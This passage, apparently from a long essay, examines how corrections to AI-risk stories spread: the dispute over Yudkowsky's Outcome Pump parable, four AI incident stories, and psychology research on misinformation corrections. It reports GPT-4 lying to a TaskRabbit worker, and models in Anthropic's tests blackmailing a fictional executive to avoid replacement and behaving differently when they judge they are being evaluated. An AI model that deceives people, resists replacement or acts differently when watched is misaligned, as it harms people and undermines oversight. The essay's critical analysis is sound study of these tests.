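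The evidence from the models was more mixed than Barnett's summary of it. Gwern, another LessWrong user, had asked ChatGPT every week for about a year to write a poem that didn't rhyme. It almost always wrote rhyming verse, although it could identify rhymes correctly in a separate session. A model can therefore interpret a request correctly and still do something else. But an unwanted rhyme is a much less serious failure than an exploding building, and Barnett had claimed only that models usually do what people intend.

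### The argument over the note

Barnett replied to the note in a comment under the essay, probably in October 2024. He couldn't tell whether Yudkowsky meant him, but he said he had never attributed the claim about understanding to MIRI and that his post had made this clear several times. He said the distinction matters because, if people have a reliable function for scoring outcomes, an AI needs to care only about maximizing that function, which is much simpler to point to than human values.

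Yudkowsky answered that the essay makes a narrower point, about the complexity of what people have to get inside the AI. He wrote that a perfect black box for judging outcomes might simplify some approaches to alignment but wouldn't make the contents less complex. He also doubted that anyone could simply connect the function to the AI, since the function would need some physical form. If that form were a person pressing a button, the AI might drug the person or build a robot to seize the button. He asked Barnett not to confuse an objection to some larger claim with an objection to the essay.

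Barnett said that he was also making a narrow point, about outer alignment, and that the difficulty of inner alignment didn't refute it. He thought the Outcome Pump story clearly portrayed an outer alignment problem, since the user has to specify which outcomes are safe. Yudkowsky called the distinction between inner and outer alignment "both ahistorical and unYudkowskian", because someone else had invented it years after he wrote the essay. He wrote that he had meant to illustrate that "crisp physical predicates", such as distance from a building, don't capture what you want.

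A third commenter then said that, as far as they could tell, Barnett wasn't disputing this. They thought he was disputing the larger argument that Yudkowsky had mentioned in the note, in roughly the form MIRI held in 2016 and 2017. The commenter had checked Barnett's post and found that it mentions the essay only twice, in minor ways, and that nothing in the post depends on whether the essay is correct by itself. Barnett confirmed that this was his position.

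The third commenter seems to be right. A complete description of human values may be very long, and a language model may still contain a usable one, so Yudkowsky's narrow point and Barnett's criticism can both be true. Yudkowsky wrote the note to stop one misreading, then treated a different criticism as if it were closely related to that misreading. Another commenter guessed that he had seen so many bad versions of the objection that he was now too quick to mistake new versions for them. This commenter admitted to having misunderstood Barnett for a while too.

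Part of the trouble was that the note refers to a larger argument without setting it out. One participant tried to reconstruct it and came up with two candidates:

- People don't know how to control which values an AI ends up with, and values as complex as ours are unlikely to appear by chance.
- Complex values are hard to point to, so giving them to an AI takes a lot of work.

Barnett's evidence counts only against the argument about pointing. But another commenter replied that complexity adds very little to the argument about chance. If it takes N bits to specify a set of values, a random string of that length has a 1 in 2^N chance of matching them. With 20 bits, the chance is about one in a million, so an AI with random values would almost certainly miss human values even if they were simple. Yudkowsky could have prevented some of this disagreement by adding a sentence or two on how the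 complexity of values was supposed to make alignment hard.

### Is the essay about AI?

The note is right that the Outcome Pump isn't an AI, and the 2007 text hardly discusses AI beyond comparing patching a wish to programming an arithmetic system one sum at a time, and mentioning a chess program. But it also opens by classifying genies by their power and intelligence and puts the Pump among those "for which no wish is safe", which is odd for a story about a device.

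Yudkowsky's other writing from the time points to AI more directly. In November 2007 he linked to the essay from another one, in a passage about people who "wish to the genie of an imagined AI". When a reader objected that engineers would design an Outcome Pump to be controllable, he answered that a powerful enough Pump could wish for more powerful Pumps, and that trial and error could not control the resulting explosion of power. The reader then followed the link on Yudkowsky's name, found material about AI, and replied that Yudkowsky's worry now made sense.

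*The hidden complexity of wishes* (2023), an animated version by Rational Animations, also brought the story to a new audience as a story about AI shortly before he added the note. Its description connects the Pump to the difficulty of making AIs follow goals that track human values. The animators used the film to introduce a series on outer alignment, so viewers had reason to think it was about that. The animators also said that Yudkowsky had approved their small changes to his text, but that doesn't mean he approved of the description.

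One commenter put much of this to Yudkowsky, who conceded that the essay "certainly bears upon AI". He said he had used an unintelligent device to talk about the task itself instead of any particular machine for doing it. This explanation is easier to defend than the note, where the qualification depends on the word "literally". The commenter replied that readers of a parable have to work out which details carry over. They shouldn't conclude from the Pump that AIs will be unintelligent, just as they shouldn't look for the kingdom of heaven in oysters because it is said to be like a pearl. The commenter hadn't seen anyone misread the Pump that way, but understood why Yudkowsky wanted a clarification at the top.

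Another reason to think the essay needs AI is that the Pump, taken literally, may not be very dangerous, because it selects among things that could have happened anyway. A reader pointed out that people escape from burning buildings much more often than explosions hurl them out. Suppose your mother has a one in ten chance of a rescue that takes her at least 100 metres away, and a one in a million chance of an explosion that throws her that far. If the Pump accepts any distance of at least 100 metres equally, rescue remains 100,000 times as likely as the explosion. The explosion becomes more likely than rescue only if the goal rewards extra distance steeply enough to overcome that ratio. Yudkowsky's warning that no wish is safe makes more sense for a powerful intelligence that searches for whatever scores highest.

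A later reviewer of Barnett's post wrote that Yudkowsky's note on the essay was "implausibly denying that it is an AI parable", and that the early responses had attacked Barnett for claims he did not make. The reviewer thought that many people besides MIRI's researchers had changed their minds between 2007 and 2023 about extracting human values, and that it is easy to forget having done so. The writer of a further comment, labelled "mostly feelings", called the essay "a glorious parable about AI and genies" and refused to follow the author's instructions to read it more narrowly. The commenter argued that someone who read the essays in 2024 would know what they said better than someone who had read them in 2008.

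That also applies to authors' memories of their own work. Yudkowsky's note is good evidence of what he thought in 2024, but his comments from 2007 are better evidence of what he meant then. Nothing in those comments suggests that a superintelligence would fail to understand people, which supports him against the misreading he named. But they count against his suggestion that the absence of an AI from the example shows what the essay is about.

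His complaint about anachronism also conflicts somewhat with LessWrong's paperclip page, which uses the same distinction to explain what he meant in 2003, and with his own explanation in 2022, which does the same. The two positions aren't strictly contradictory, because he told Barnett that he sometimes uses the terms where they seem to fit unambiguously. But if either example deserves a label from 2019, the Outcome Pump does, because the essay describes, step by step, a user specifying the wrong goal.

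### Dated notes and silent edits

Because Yudkowsky dated and initialled his note and kept it separate from the essay, readers could compare the two and decide whether he had described the essay correctly. Newspapers do something similar when they append a correction to a story. If he had quietly rewritten the opening to explain what the Pump stood for, new readers might have found the essay clearer, but they would not have known that he had added the explanation more than sixteen years later. Anyone who had quoted the old opening would also have seemed to be misquoting him.

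Barnett's post opens with an undated note, marked "ETA" for "edited to add", in which he denies saying that MIRI thought AIs wouldn't understand human values. The third commenter defended Barnett but had to limit the defence to the current version, because Barnett had edited the post over time. Readers today can't tell from the page which clarifications his first critics had ignored and which he wrote in response to them. Similarly, the current text of LessWrong's paperclip page doesn't show when each claim about Yudkowsky's intentions was added, although the revision history does.

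Yudkowsky's note appears above the essay on both LessWrong and GreaterWrong, but people who know the story only from the animation won't see it. Other LessWrong authors were still linking to the essay in May 2026, but the links don't show how they understood it. There is no sign that anyone has compared how readers understand the essay with and without the note.

Most of the people who saw the correction and argued about it didn't need it. Cubefox and Barnett both already accepted that understanding and caring are different. They responded to the note by explaining their actual objections again, which Barnett found difficult. He later wrote that he had been "too careless" with his language and that people had misinterpreted his post in a predictable direction. He thought more effort would have reduced the misinterpretation a fair bit, though he wasn't sure anything could have eliminated it.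 He said that if he rewrote the post, he would give about five independent examples of what he meant.

In a review of his own post a year later, Barnett restated his argument without the history of MIRI's views. He wrote that around 2015 many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to follow its goal too literally, and that language models mostly don't behave this way. His example of the old expectation was an AI that is told to "make as many paperclips as you can" and takes the instruction literally. This may be a fair account of what many people believed, but Yudkowsky had been trying to correct that version of the paperclip story since 2018.

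## How far have corrections to reported AI incidents travelled?

Yudkowsky and his readers disagreed about what an essay meant, which is hard to settle even when the author joins in. Reports of events should be easier to correct, because people can check whether the events happened. Four well-known stories about AI have been corrected in this way. A military drone probably never killed its operator, and a neural network probably never learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks. GPT-4 did lie to a gig worker and Claude did blackmail an executive, but both happened in researchers' tests, and people often repeat the stories without mentioning the test conditions.

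### The drone that killed its operator

Robinson and Bridgewater (2023), in *Highlights from the RAeS Future Combat Air & Space Capabilities Summit*, summarised the talks at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference on air combat, held in London on 23 and 24 May 2023. They reported that Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, described "one simulated test" of a drone whose task was to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites, while a human gave the final permission for each strike. By their account, the drone had learned in training that destroying the sites was the preferred option, decided that the human's refusals were getting in the way of this mission, and "attacked the operator in the simulation".

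This was probably a fair account of what the audience heard. DefenseScoop's *What the Pentagon can learn from the saga of the rogue AI-enabled drone* quotes Hamilton's words on stage, which begin "We were training it in simulation". Those words describe a test, so journalists who reported a real simulation had not misunderstood him.

As a thought experiment, the story has nearly the same plot as Russell's coffee robot, and readers can follow the reasoning without a simulation. It made news because a real simulation would have added evidence that training can lead a military system to find this strategy by itself.

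Willison quoted the summary on his blog on Thursday, 1 June. The Air Force responded the next day that Hamilton's remarks "were taken out of context and were meant to be anecdotal", according to Fox News' *Air Force pushes back on claim that military AI drone sim killed operator*. Hamilton also told the Society's magazine that he "misspoke". Aviacionline reported that the Society then announced its report again with "UPDATED" in front.

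Daily Kos' *AI Drone Operator Frags Its Commanding Officer* reproduces the update, which describes the drone scenario as a thought experiment from outside the military. Hamilton said, "We've never run that experiment", and that the Air Force wouldn't need to run it to see that the outcome was plausible. He also said the Air Force had not tested any weaponised AI in this way, in reality or in simulation.

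The two explanations don't quite match, since "taken out of context" puts the fault on the people who reported the talk and "misspoke" puts it on Hamilton. An anecdote is also usually about something that happened. Neither explanation is a reason to think there was a simulation, but a reader who already distrusts the Air Force could take the denial for a cover-up and cite Hamilton's original words as evidence.

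Sites handled the correction in different ways. Willison added an update directly under his quotation. Jalopnik, which had repeated the story, published a new article, *Colonel "Misspoke", AI Drone Didn't Actually 'Kill' A Human Operator*, that quotes the original summary so readers can see what changed. Fox rewrote its article around the denial, although the web address still contains the old claim. Fox's correction apparently did not reach DP Tribune, which still has what seems to be a copy of the earlier article under a headline about a drone simulation that kills its operator.

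Daily Kos published the Society's update under a headline that presents the killing as real. Someone who sees only the headline, for example in search results, will get the false version even though the page contains the correction.

### GPT-4 and the TaskRabbit worker

The second story comes from OpenAI's March 2023 paper on GPT-4. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), whose evaluation team later became METR, had tested an early version of the model. A user in the forum thread *Is AI Training Itself a Recipe for Errors?* quotes OpenAI's description. The model messages a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people to do small jobs, to get a CAPTCHA solved. The worker asks, with a laugh, whether it is a robot. The model, "when prompted to reason out loud", reasons that it should hide being a robot and make up an excuse. It tells the worker that it has a vision impairment, and the worker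 provides the results.

All five steps happened, but OpenAI's description leaves out most of the help the model received. ARC Evals' *The TaskRabbit example*, a six-page transcript with commentary, describes that help. In their opening prompt, the researchers explained that the model could not solve CAPTCHAs and would want to use 2Captcha, a service that solves them for a fee. Opening a 2Captcha account requires solving a CAPTCHA, so they told the model to hire a human to open the account. They also gave it a TaskRabbit account, the false name Mary Brown and a debit card with $250 on it.

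The model couldn't use a web browser, so it typed commands such as "click on Log in", and a researcher carried them out and described the resulting page in text. The researcher was "fairly forgiving" when a command was unclear. Working this way, the model wrote the job advertisement, offered $20 and chose a worker from a list. The worker opened the account without asking whether the customer was human.

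The model then checked that the account worked and met another CAPTCHA at the login page. It reasoned that it could delegate the problem to another copy of itself. A researcher deleted this reasoning and wrote a replacement, which ended "However my Tasker does know how to solve Captchas." The model sent the worker a screenshot and entered the answer it received, but then met a second CAPTCHA. When it returned with that one, the worker asked the famous question, accepted the excuse and sent an answer about five minutes later. The model left a five-star review and a 10% tip before submitting the answer, and by then the CAPTCHA had expired. The researcher didn't want to trouble the worker again and stopped the test.

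GPT-4 did not think of hiring a human, and it never got into the account. It did write the lie, though, and nobody had suggested lying, so people who have read the whole transcript can still defend the sentence "GPT-4 lied to a worker to get a CAPTCHA solved". But the researchers contributed to the deception, since they had chosen the name "Mary", and the worker had been chatting with "Mary" for almost an hour.

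The ARC Evals researchers wanted to explore capabilities "just beyond the reach of current models", so they allowed humans to step in when the model was stuck for what seemed a trivial reason. This is a sensible way to find out what a slightly better model might do, but most retellings present the result as what GPT-4 could do alone, which the method is poorly suited to test.

The team disclosed the help in stages. According to the blog post *Modern-day Ghost Stories*, an earlier ARC report mentioned the simulated browser in a note that appeared only when readers hovered over the text. The main text described the model navigating to TaskRabbit and creating a task. Barnes (2023) links to the full transcript in *ARC Evals new report*, a post introducing a different study. LessWrong's *METR (org)* page dates the post to 1 August 2023, four and a half months after the story broke. Near the end,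 Barnes mentions that the TaskRabbit excerpt had received "more attention than we anticipated" and tells interested readers where to learn more.

By then the short version had spread widely. Boing Boing (2023) printed OpenAI's steps on 16 March, and Cox covered them for Vice under a web address about an "unwitting" worker. The AI Incident Database's *TaskRabbit worker* page dates the case to 15 March and lists the worker as the party harmed. In May, The Spectator Australia told readers that the chatbot had used TaskRabbit "on its own (although under a former instruction)", where the parenthesis nearly corrects the claim before it. Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Can Lie on TaskRabbit* reversed the roles, describing GPT-4 as posing as a blind worker on the site. But it made clear that researchers had used the model to do this, which other outlets with more accurate accounts of the events had left out.

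People kept repeating the uncorrected version after the transcript was available. In October 2024 someone wrote a Community Note for a post about the case on the social network X, where users can propose such corrections to one another's posts. The note, preserved by Birdwatch Archive (2024), explained that researchers had simulated the browser and prompted the model to use TaskRabbit, and it linked to an analysis by the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell. It isn't clear whether X ever displayed the note to readers. *Modern-day Ghost Stories* also quotes the journalist Gary Rivlin's book *AI Valley*, which calls it "maybe most frightening" that GPT-4 could hire a human and then lie about it.

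Some later accounts did mention the help researchers gave GPT-4. The same blog post quotes TIME's explanation that researchers "had to nudge GPT-4 with a hint". Landes's article, *GPT-4 Lied About Being Blind to Trick a Human Worker*, mentions "human guidance" in the text but not in the headline.

The blog post shows that a correction can introduce new errors. Its author read the transcript and was right that the final CAPTCHA timed out, but wrote that GPT-4 lied only after ARC's staff had directed it to log into the new account. In the transcript, the model decides on its own to log in, and the researcher intervenes only when it meets the next CAPTCHA. This small mistake makes the model look more passive than it was, whereas the original story made it look more independent.

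### Claude's blackmail of a fictional executive

Anthropic's blackmail story began in the Claude 4 system card, its 2025 report on the model's safety tests. Researchers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that a new system would soon replace it and that the engineer replacing it was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair. Willison, who quotes the passage in *Agentic Misalignment*, called this one of the most entertaining details in the system card and noted that it had unsurprisingly attracted a lot of media attention.

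Anthropic then published what it called the full story. *Agentic Misalignment* covers 16 models from several developers, with 100 runs of each in the main blackmail test. Each model played "Alex", an AI that reads a fictional company's email and can send messages without approval. The researchers instructed Alex to serve American interests. Alex then learned from the emails that the company was changing direction, that an executive called Kyle would replace Alex that afternoon with a system that had opposite goals, and that Kyle was having an affair.

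The researchers tried to close off every alternative to blackmail. The emails implied that colleagues had already failed to change Kyle's mind, that the chief executive and the board were out of reach, and that Kyle's likely successors agreed with him. The researchers had also repeatedly revised the prompts to make harmful behaviour more likely in two of Anthropic's own models.

Under these conditions Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 in 80% and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. At the low end, the rate was 15% for GPT-4o, 9% for Qwen3 and zero for Llama 4 Maverick. The rates depended heavily on details. When the researchers removed the conflict over goals and left only the threat of replacement, GPT-4.1's rate fell to zero, while Claude Opus 4 still blackmailed Kyle in 86% of runs. When they removed the threat as well, no model blackmailed him. Telling Claude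 Opus 4 not to use personal affairs as leverage, along with two other prohibitions, cut its rate from 96% to 37%.

Unlike OpenAI's description of the TaskRabbit test, Anthropic's account has its main caveats on the same page as its results. In a note near the top, the researchers explain that everything happened in simulations with fictional people. Further down, they say that they forced the models to choose between failure and harm, whereas real workplaces usually offer other options. They also warn of a "Chekhov's gun" effect, in which a model uses the affair because it is in the story. In 2025 they knew of no such case in real use, and they wrote that the research "in no way suggested" that models tend to blackmail people spontaneously.

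Headlines leave out much of this. VentureBeat announced that leading models had shown "up to 96%" blackmail rates against executives. A reader could take this to mean that the models blackmail nearly every executive they deal with. The article mentions the conflict over goals, but its range of 65% to 96% leaves out five of the 16 models.

The repetitions have continued. Sluijs (2026), in *Agentic Misalignment Threat File*, presents the results on a page styled as a restricted dossier. The page acknowledges that researchers deliberately stress-tested the models, but its summary panel lists "Lethal Action" beside "Majority of Models". That entry refers to a separate test in which a model could cancel an emergency alert and leave Kyle to die in a server room. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived" and reported results for only ten models, excluding those that sometimes cancelled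 the alert even when the scenario gave them no reason to let him die.

The most serious objection to the blackmail test is that it measures how models complete a contrived story and tells us little about how they would behave in real work. Anthropic's researchers tested this by adding a notice that asked Claude Opus 4 to consider first whether it was in an evaluation or a real deployment. Across 500 runs, the model resorted to blackmail in 55.1% of the cases where it stated that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it stated that it was in an evaluation. Because the model behaved worse when it seemed to believe the story, the researchers concluded that their tests might underestimate the problem.

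This reply is weaker than it sounds. The model sorted itself into the two groups, and it may have been more likely to call the scenario real in runs where it was already heading towards blackmail. The researchers also acknowledge that a model's written reasoning may not reflect what drives its behaviour. The same figures also partly support the objection, because they show that just asking the model whether it was in a test made blackmail far less common. Claude Opus 4 called the scenario real in about 107 runs and an evaluation in about 324, which gives roughly 80 cases of blackmail across both groups. Even if it had blackmailed Kyle in all 69 runs where it gave no verdict, the overall rate would be 30%. Without the notice, the rate was 86% or 96%, depending on the version of the test.

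The fairest short version might be that many models blackmailed a fictional executive when researchers left them no other way to avoid being replaced. It is only slightly longer than the usual version but includes the most important condition. It also keeps the finding that interested Anthropic, that safety training had not prevented the behaviour.

### The neural network that learned the weather

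The tank story is much older than the others. In the usual version, the US Army trained a neural network to spot tanks hidden among trees. The first photographs with tanks had been taken on a cloudy day and those without on a sunny one, so the network learned to recognise the weather. It did well on those photographs but failed on new ones. People tell the story to warn that a system can learn a feature that happens to coincide with the right answer in its training data, as the agent in Hubinger and colleagues' maze could learn to seek red objects.

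The blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk), in *Detecting Tanks*, traced the tank story to a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, who introduced it as a "legend". Gwern, in *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, collected many more versions and concluded that the story as usually told is definitely not real. No version leads to an original report. The versions differ on almost everything, including whether the research took place in the 1960s or the 1980s, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or made of plywood, and whether the network detected clouds, shadows or a difference in film development. One recollection from 1984 describes training pigeons instead of a neural network.

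Gwern thinks the story grew out of a question asked at a talk. In 2013 the computer scientist Edward Fredkin told Yudkowsky by email that about fifty years earlier he had heard a talk on a network that could detect tanks in pictures. Fredkin had stood up and said that one picture was obviously from a sunny day and the other from a cloudy day, so the network had merely learned to tell bright from dim. Gwern thinks people who repeated this remark gradually began to describe the possible flaw as one that had been discovered, and later added that an embarrassed army had discovered it.

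The talk may have been about a system that Laveen Kanal and a colleague built in the early 1960s to find tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later recalled that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. The system removed differences in overall brightness during processing, so it probably could not have made the famous mistake. But Gwern is guessing that Fredkin's talk was about Kanal's project, and the record is incomplete because the reports were classified. The search strongly suggests that nobody has evidence for the story, but it does not quite prove that nothing like it ever happened.

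People doubted the story long before Gwern investigated it, but their doubts did little to stop it spreading. The Dreyfus article calls it a legend, but Hubert Dreyfus dropped that word when he retold the story in a book the same year. In 1994 a contributor to an online digest about computer risks asked whether it had actually happened. Neil Fraser, a programmer, wrote in 1998 that it might be apocryphal, "but it doesn't really matter", because it illustrated the problem perfectly. Yudkowsky told it in 2008 but warned that he had never found an original source. These writers chose retention, in the terms used for the paperclip maximizer, and readers could forget the warning.

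On 9 October 2017 a New York Times article attributed the tank story to Tomaso Poggio of MIT, who offered it as a parable. The article then described what the Army had done in the plain past tense, as it would real events. A week later JoshTriplett (2017) posted a link to Gwern's essay on the programmers' forum Hacker News, under the title *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*. The post received 161 points and 61 comments, so the correction had an interested audience, though surely a much smaller one than the newspaper's.

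Gwern argues against telling the story even as a useful fiction. A legend can't show how common or serious the problem is, and people who build tools to detect it need real cases to test them on. The story also suggests that AI systems are toys whose failures are easy to spot. Gwern worries more about systems with the wrong objective, because better training makes them more effective at pursuing it. When a network relies on the weather, by contrast, people can collect its mistakes and use them to retrain it.

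Real cases can replace the tank story. Gwern quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, whose project trained a system to identify 54 classes of insects. Student workers photographed the specimens in alcohol, one class at a time, and the bubbles varied from day to day. The system learned to recognize the bubbles instead of the insects. This case teaches the same lesson as the tank story, and it comes from a named witness who is credible because the mistake embarrassed him.

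Retellings can distort real examples too. Researchers deliberately trained a bad image classifier that recognised wolves by the snow behind them, to see whether their method for explaining classifiers would help people notice the flaw. In 2017 the writer Evgeniy Nikolaychuk retold this as a network that had learned the wrong lesson by accident. People make a similar mistake about the blackmail test when they leave out that researchers set out to produce the bad behaviour.

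### How the four corrections compare

| Story | When the correction appeared | Who issued it | Where it appears | Latest dated repetition found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drone | About ten days after the talk | Hamilton and the US Air Force | In the Society's updated report | 1 June 2023, since corrected by Willison |
| TaskRabbit | Full transcript by 1 August 2023, four and a half months after the story | ARC Evals | In a separate document | October 2024, in a post that drew a Community Note |
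| Blackmail | With the full results | Anthropic | On the same page as the results | 2026, by Sluijs |
| Tanks | By October 2017, 25 years after the 1992 article | jefftk and Gwern | In independent essays, as no original is known | 9 October 2017, in the New York Times |

The drone correction seems to have travelled best, at least among the outlets that first spread the story. It was quick and simple (the test never happened), and it came from the man who had told the story. A colonel retracting a sensational claim is also news, so outlets had a reason to publish it. The TaskRabbit correction is much harder to pass on because the test did happen and the model did lie. Anyone correcting the story has to explain the prompt, the simulated browser and the hint, and then say which part is still true.

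Publishing caveats early isn't enough. Anthropic included them when it released the full results, and people still repeated the 96% figure without them. Putting the correction on the original page doesn't seem to be enough either, since most people who repeat a story have probably read somebody else's version of it. We can't tell how much each of these factors matters from only four cases, which also differ in age, subject and fame.

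The last column of the table is the easiest to misuse. A late repetition shows that at least one person was still spreading the uncorrected version on that date, but not how many people believed it. The lack of a later date doesn't show that the story has stopped spreading. Several of the repetitions, including DP Tribune's copy of the drone story, have no date.

Even a complete list of repetitions would not show what share of readers a correction had reached, because people who learn that a story is false mostly stop telling it and so don't appear in the list. Suppose 1,000 people read a false story, 900 of them later see the correction, and 10 of the other 100 write posts repeating the story. A search would find 10 uncorrected posts. It would also find 10 if only 100 people had seen the correction and 10 of the other 900 had repeated the story.

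Searches also over-represent errors in other ways. A search for "drone killed operator" will find pages that use those words, including old pages that nobody reads any more. An article copied to 20 websites counts 20 times, while a newspaper article with a million readers counts once. Searches miss conversations, lectures and most private messages, and the tank story apparently spread largely through classes and conferences. To estimate the share, someone would have to ask a representative sample of people what they had heard and whether they had also heard the correction. Even then, the answers would show only whom the correction had reached, and people who remember a correction can still be influenced by the story.

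## What do studies of corrections in other fields show?

Psychologists have tested corrections for decades, mostly on invented news reports, and their results help predict what a note on an AI risk example can do. A correction has to reach people who know the false version and then change what they believe. If it reaches 10% of a story's readers and convinces half of them, it changes the beliefs of only 5% of readers. Convincing everyone it reached would raise that only to 10%. Most experiments measure only how convincing a correction is, because the researchers give it directly to the participants.

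### The warehouse fire

People often keep reasoning from information after they learn it was wrong, which psychologists call the continued influence effect. The best-known evidence comes from Johnson and Seifert's *Sources of the Continued Influence Effect* (1994), which used a series of reports about a warehouse fire. Their conference paper *Correcting Causal Explanations in Memory* (1993) describes two experiments with these reports.

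In one of them, 61 students read 13 short messages about the investigation. Two groups read in the fifth message that a closet near a short circuit contained oil paint and pressurized gas cylinders. One of these groups read in the eleventh message that the closet had contained neither, while the other saw no correction. A control group read that the closet was empty and that a store across the street sold paint and gas cylinders. The students then answered questions such as what could have caused the explosions, and a coder counted the answers consistent with a fire caused by carelessly stored paint and gas.

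Students who never saw the correction gave 3.88 such answers on average. Those who saw it gave 3.40, which was not a statistically significant difference, even though 80% of them remembered the correction. The control group gave only 1.13, although 80% of them remembered what the store sold. So remembering the paint and gas was not enough to make students use them in their answers. Johnson and Seifert concluded that people keep using the withdrawn information because it explains the fire and the correction offers no other explanation.

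They tested this idea on another 81 students by giving some of them a different cause. These students learned that the closet had been empty and that investigators had found gasoline-soaked rags in suspicious circumstances.

| What the students read | Answers that fit the paint and gas | Direct references to the paint and gas |
|---|---|---|
| Paint and gas, with no correction | 4.32 | 3.47 |
| Paint and gas, then a denial | 4.14 | 3.71 |
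| Paint and gas, then a denial and signs of arson | 2.60 | 3.25 |
| Signs of arson only | 2.10 | 0.29 |

The denial alone did almost nothing. Students who had never heard of the paint and gas still gave an average of 2.10 answers that fitted them, partly because the coder also counted remarks about carelessness. Compared with that baseline, the denial with signs of arson removed more than three-quarters of the effect. Students given the signs of arson had not forgotten the paint and gas, which they still mentioned about as often. They relied less on the false information even though fewer of them remembered the correction than in the denial group (75% against 95%).

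This result gives some guidance on correcting misreadings of the paperclip maximizer. A listener who learns only that nobody told the AI to make paperclips still needs an explanation for its goal, and a factory owner's order is the obvious one. The revised story about John and Mary gives another cause, a quirk of Mary's design and training data, so it should work better than a denial. But nobody appears to have tested this, and Johnson and Seifert's students were explaining a fire, not interpreting a parable.

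Correcting the story quickly may not help much if the correction is only a denial. In the 1994 article, students who saw a correction immediately made as many inferences from the false information as students who saw the correction later in the account. But the delay was only a few messages, so this doesn't show that an outlet can safely wait a month.

### How much do corrections help?

Walter and Tukachinsky (2019), in *A meta-analytic examination of the continued influence of misinformation*, pooled 32 studies with 6,527 participants and found that corrections did not entirely remove the effect of misinformation. The remaining effect was small, with a correlation of −.05, where zero would mean no remaining effect. The warehouse denial barely worked, so it was probably less effective than a typical correction.

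Walter and Tukachinsky also found that corrections worked better when they were coherent, suited the audience's worldview and came from the source of the false information. They worked less well when that source was credible, when people had heard the claim repeatedly and when time had passed. The drone story had one of these advantages, because Colonel Hamilton withdrew his own account. The TaskRabbit story had most of the disadvantages, because it came from OpenAI and people had repeated it for months before the full transcript appeared. These two AI incidents are consistent with the pattern but can't confirm it.

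A 2023 meta-analysis had less encouraging results. It covered misinformation about science, which is probably closer to arguments about AI than a fictional fire is. According to its summary, attempts to debunk such misinformation were on average unsuccessful. The average effect was not statistically significant (d = 0.11, where d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations).

Butler, DeGutis and colleagues (2025), in *Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, objected that this figure pools two different effects. The correction effect compares people who saw the false claim and a correction with people who saw only the false claim. Persistence compares corrected people with people who never saw the false claim. The meta-analysis counted persistence as negative and averaged it with the correction effect. Simmons (2025), in *Meaningless Means #4*, compared this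 to a dieter who wants to lose ten pounds and loses five. Averaging the five pounds lost with the five pounds not lost gives zero, even though the dieter lost weight.

Simmons estimated correction and persistence separately, and found effects of 0.48 and −0.39 respectively. People changed their beliefs, but not completely. He also warned readers not to cite his numbers, because the studies differ too much for any average to be meaningful.

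In *Reply to: Corrections are effective for science misinformation*, Chan and Albarracin (2025), who conducted the meta-analysis, put the correction effect at 0.39. If beliefs follow a bell curve, the average corrected person would hold a more accurate belief than about 65% of uncorrected people. They defended the pooled figure as a measure of whether corrections eliminate a false belief, not whether they reduce it. A score of zero would mean that a correction had removed as much of the belief as it left behind. They also had a practical reason for pooling, as only 28% of the experiments measured both effects. The pattern of published results also suggested that researchers tend not to publish studies in which corrections fail.

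The separate figures are the relevant ones for deciding whether to write a correcting note, because the choice is between a note and nothing. But Chan and Albarracin's point about unpublished failures is a good reason to suspect that 0.39 is too high. The estimates also vary widely. In an earlier meta-analysis that Chan worked on, the estimated correction effect was between 1.14 and 1.33, about three times as large.

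The dispute also involves a widely misread result. Butler and colleagues found 52 papers that cited the meta-analysis and judged that 18 of them used it as evidence that corrections have little or no effect. Chan and Albarracin checked the same 52 and counted only six. Both teams had a stake in the answer, but some of the disagreement comes from the term "debunking effect". A reader who doesn't know the definition will naturally take "no debunking effect" to mean that debunking has no effect. Willison described the same kind of guess about the term "prompt injection", and here the readers were researchers citing a paper in their own field.

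### Do corrections backfire?

People who believe that corrections make readers cling harder to a mistake have a good reason not to write corrections. Much of the support for this belief goes back to a 2010 article by the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler. In *Why “backfire effects” do not explain the durability of political misperceptions*, Nyhan (2021) describes what they found and how others interpreted it.

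Nyhan and Reifler gave students mock news articles in which a politician made a dubious claim, and added a correction to some of them. In two of their five experiments, the correction increased belief in the claim among the people most inclined to accept it. They concluded that corrections "can sometimes increase" misperceptions in such groups. According to Nyhan, people then frequently took the results to mean that all corrections are counterproductive, or that this backfire effect is the main reason false beliefs last, though the study supported neither claim.

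Later studies have mostly failed to find the backfire effect. In *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, Wood and Porter (2017) tested 52 issues on more than 10,100 people, choosing polarized issues where backfire seemed most likely, and found no correction that caused it. Nyhan and Reifler then joined them in a study where correcting a claim by Donald Trump about crime made people's beliefs more accurate, regardless of which candidate they supported. Nyhan now considers backfire extremely rare.

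Another worry is that a correction has to repeat the false claim, which makes the claim more familiar and so perhaps more believable. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* (2020) reports that the only clear demonstration of this was in an unpublished manuscript about a flyer on flu vaccine myths. In *Correcting vaccine misinformation*, Ecker, Sharkey and Swire-Thompson (2023) failed to reproduce a published finding of the same kind. Repeating the claim may even help. In the eye-tracking study *Real-time processing of misinformation and its correction*, readers relied less on withdrawn information when the correction explicitly reminded them of it, perhaps because the reminder made the conflict easier to notice. This research suggests that Yudkowsky was right to describe the misreading before rejecting it in his note on the Outcome Pump.

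A note at the top of an essay also reaches newcomers who have never met the misreading. Prike, Blackley and colleagues (2023) studied such readers in *Examining the replicability of backfire effects after standalone corrections*. Some participants, who had heard nothing about a drug test, read that a Tokyo footballer would miss a match and that the reason was not a failed drug test. They were no more likely to blame drugs than people who read about the absence without the denial, either immediately or, in a second experiment, a week later. In a third experiment, the researchers chose stories that would make readers suspicious of the denial, and found mixed evidence on whether it backfired. The Air Force's denial of the drone story may also make readers suspicious, since some already distrust the military.

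### Correcting a fact and correcting a lesson

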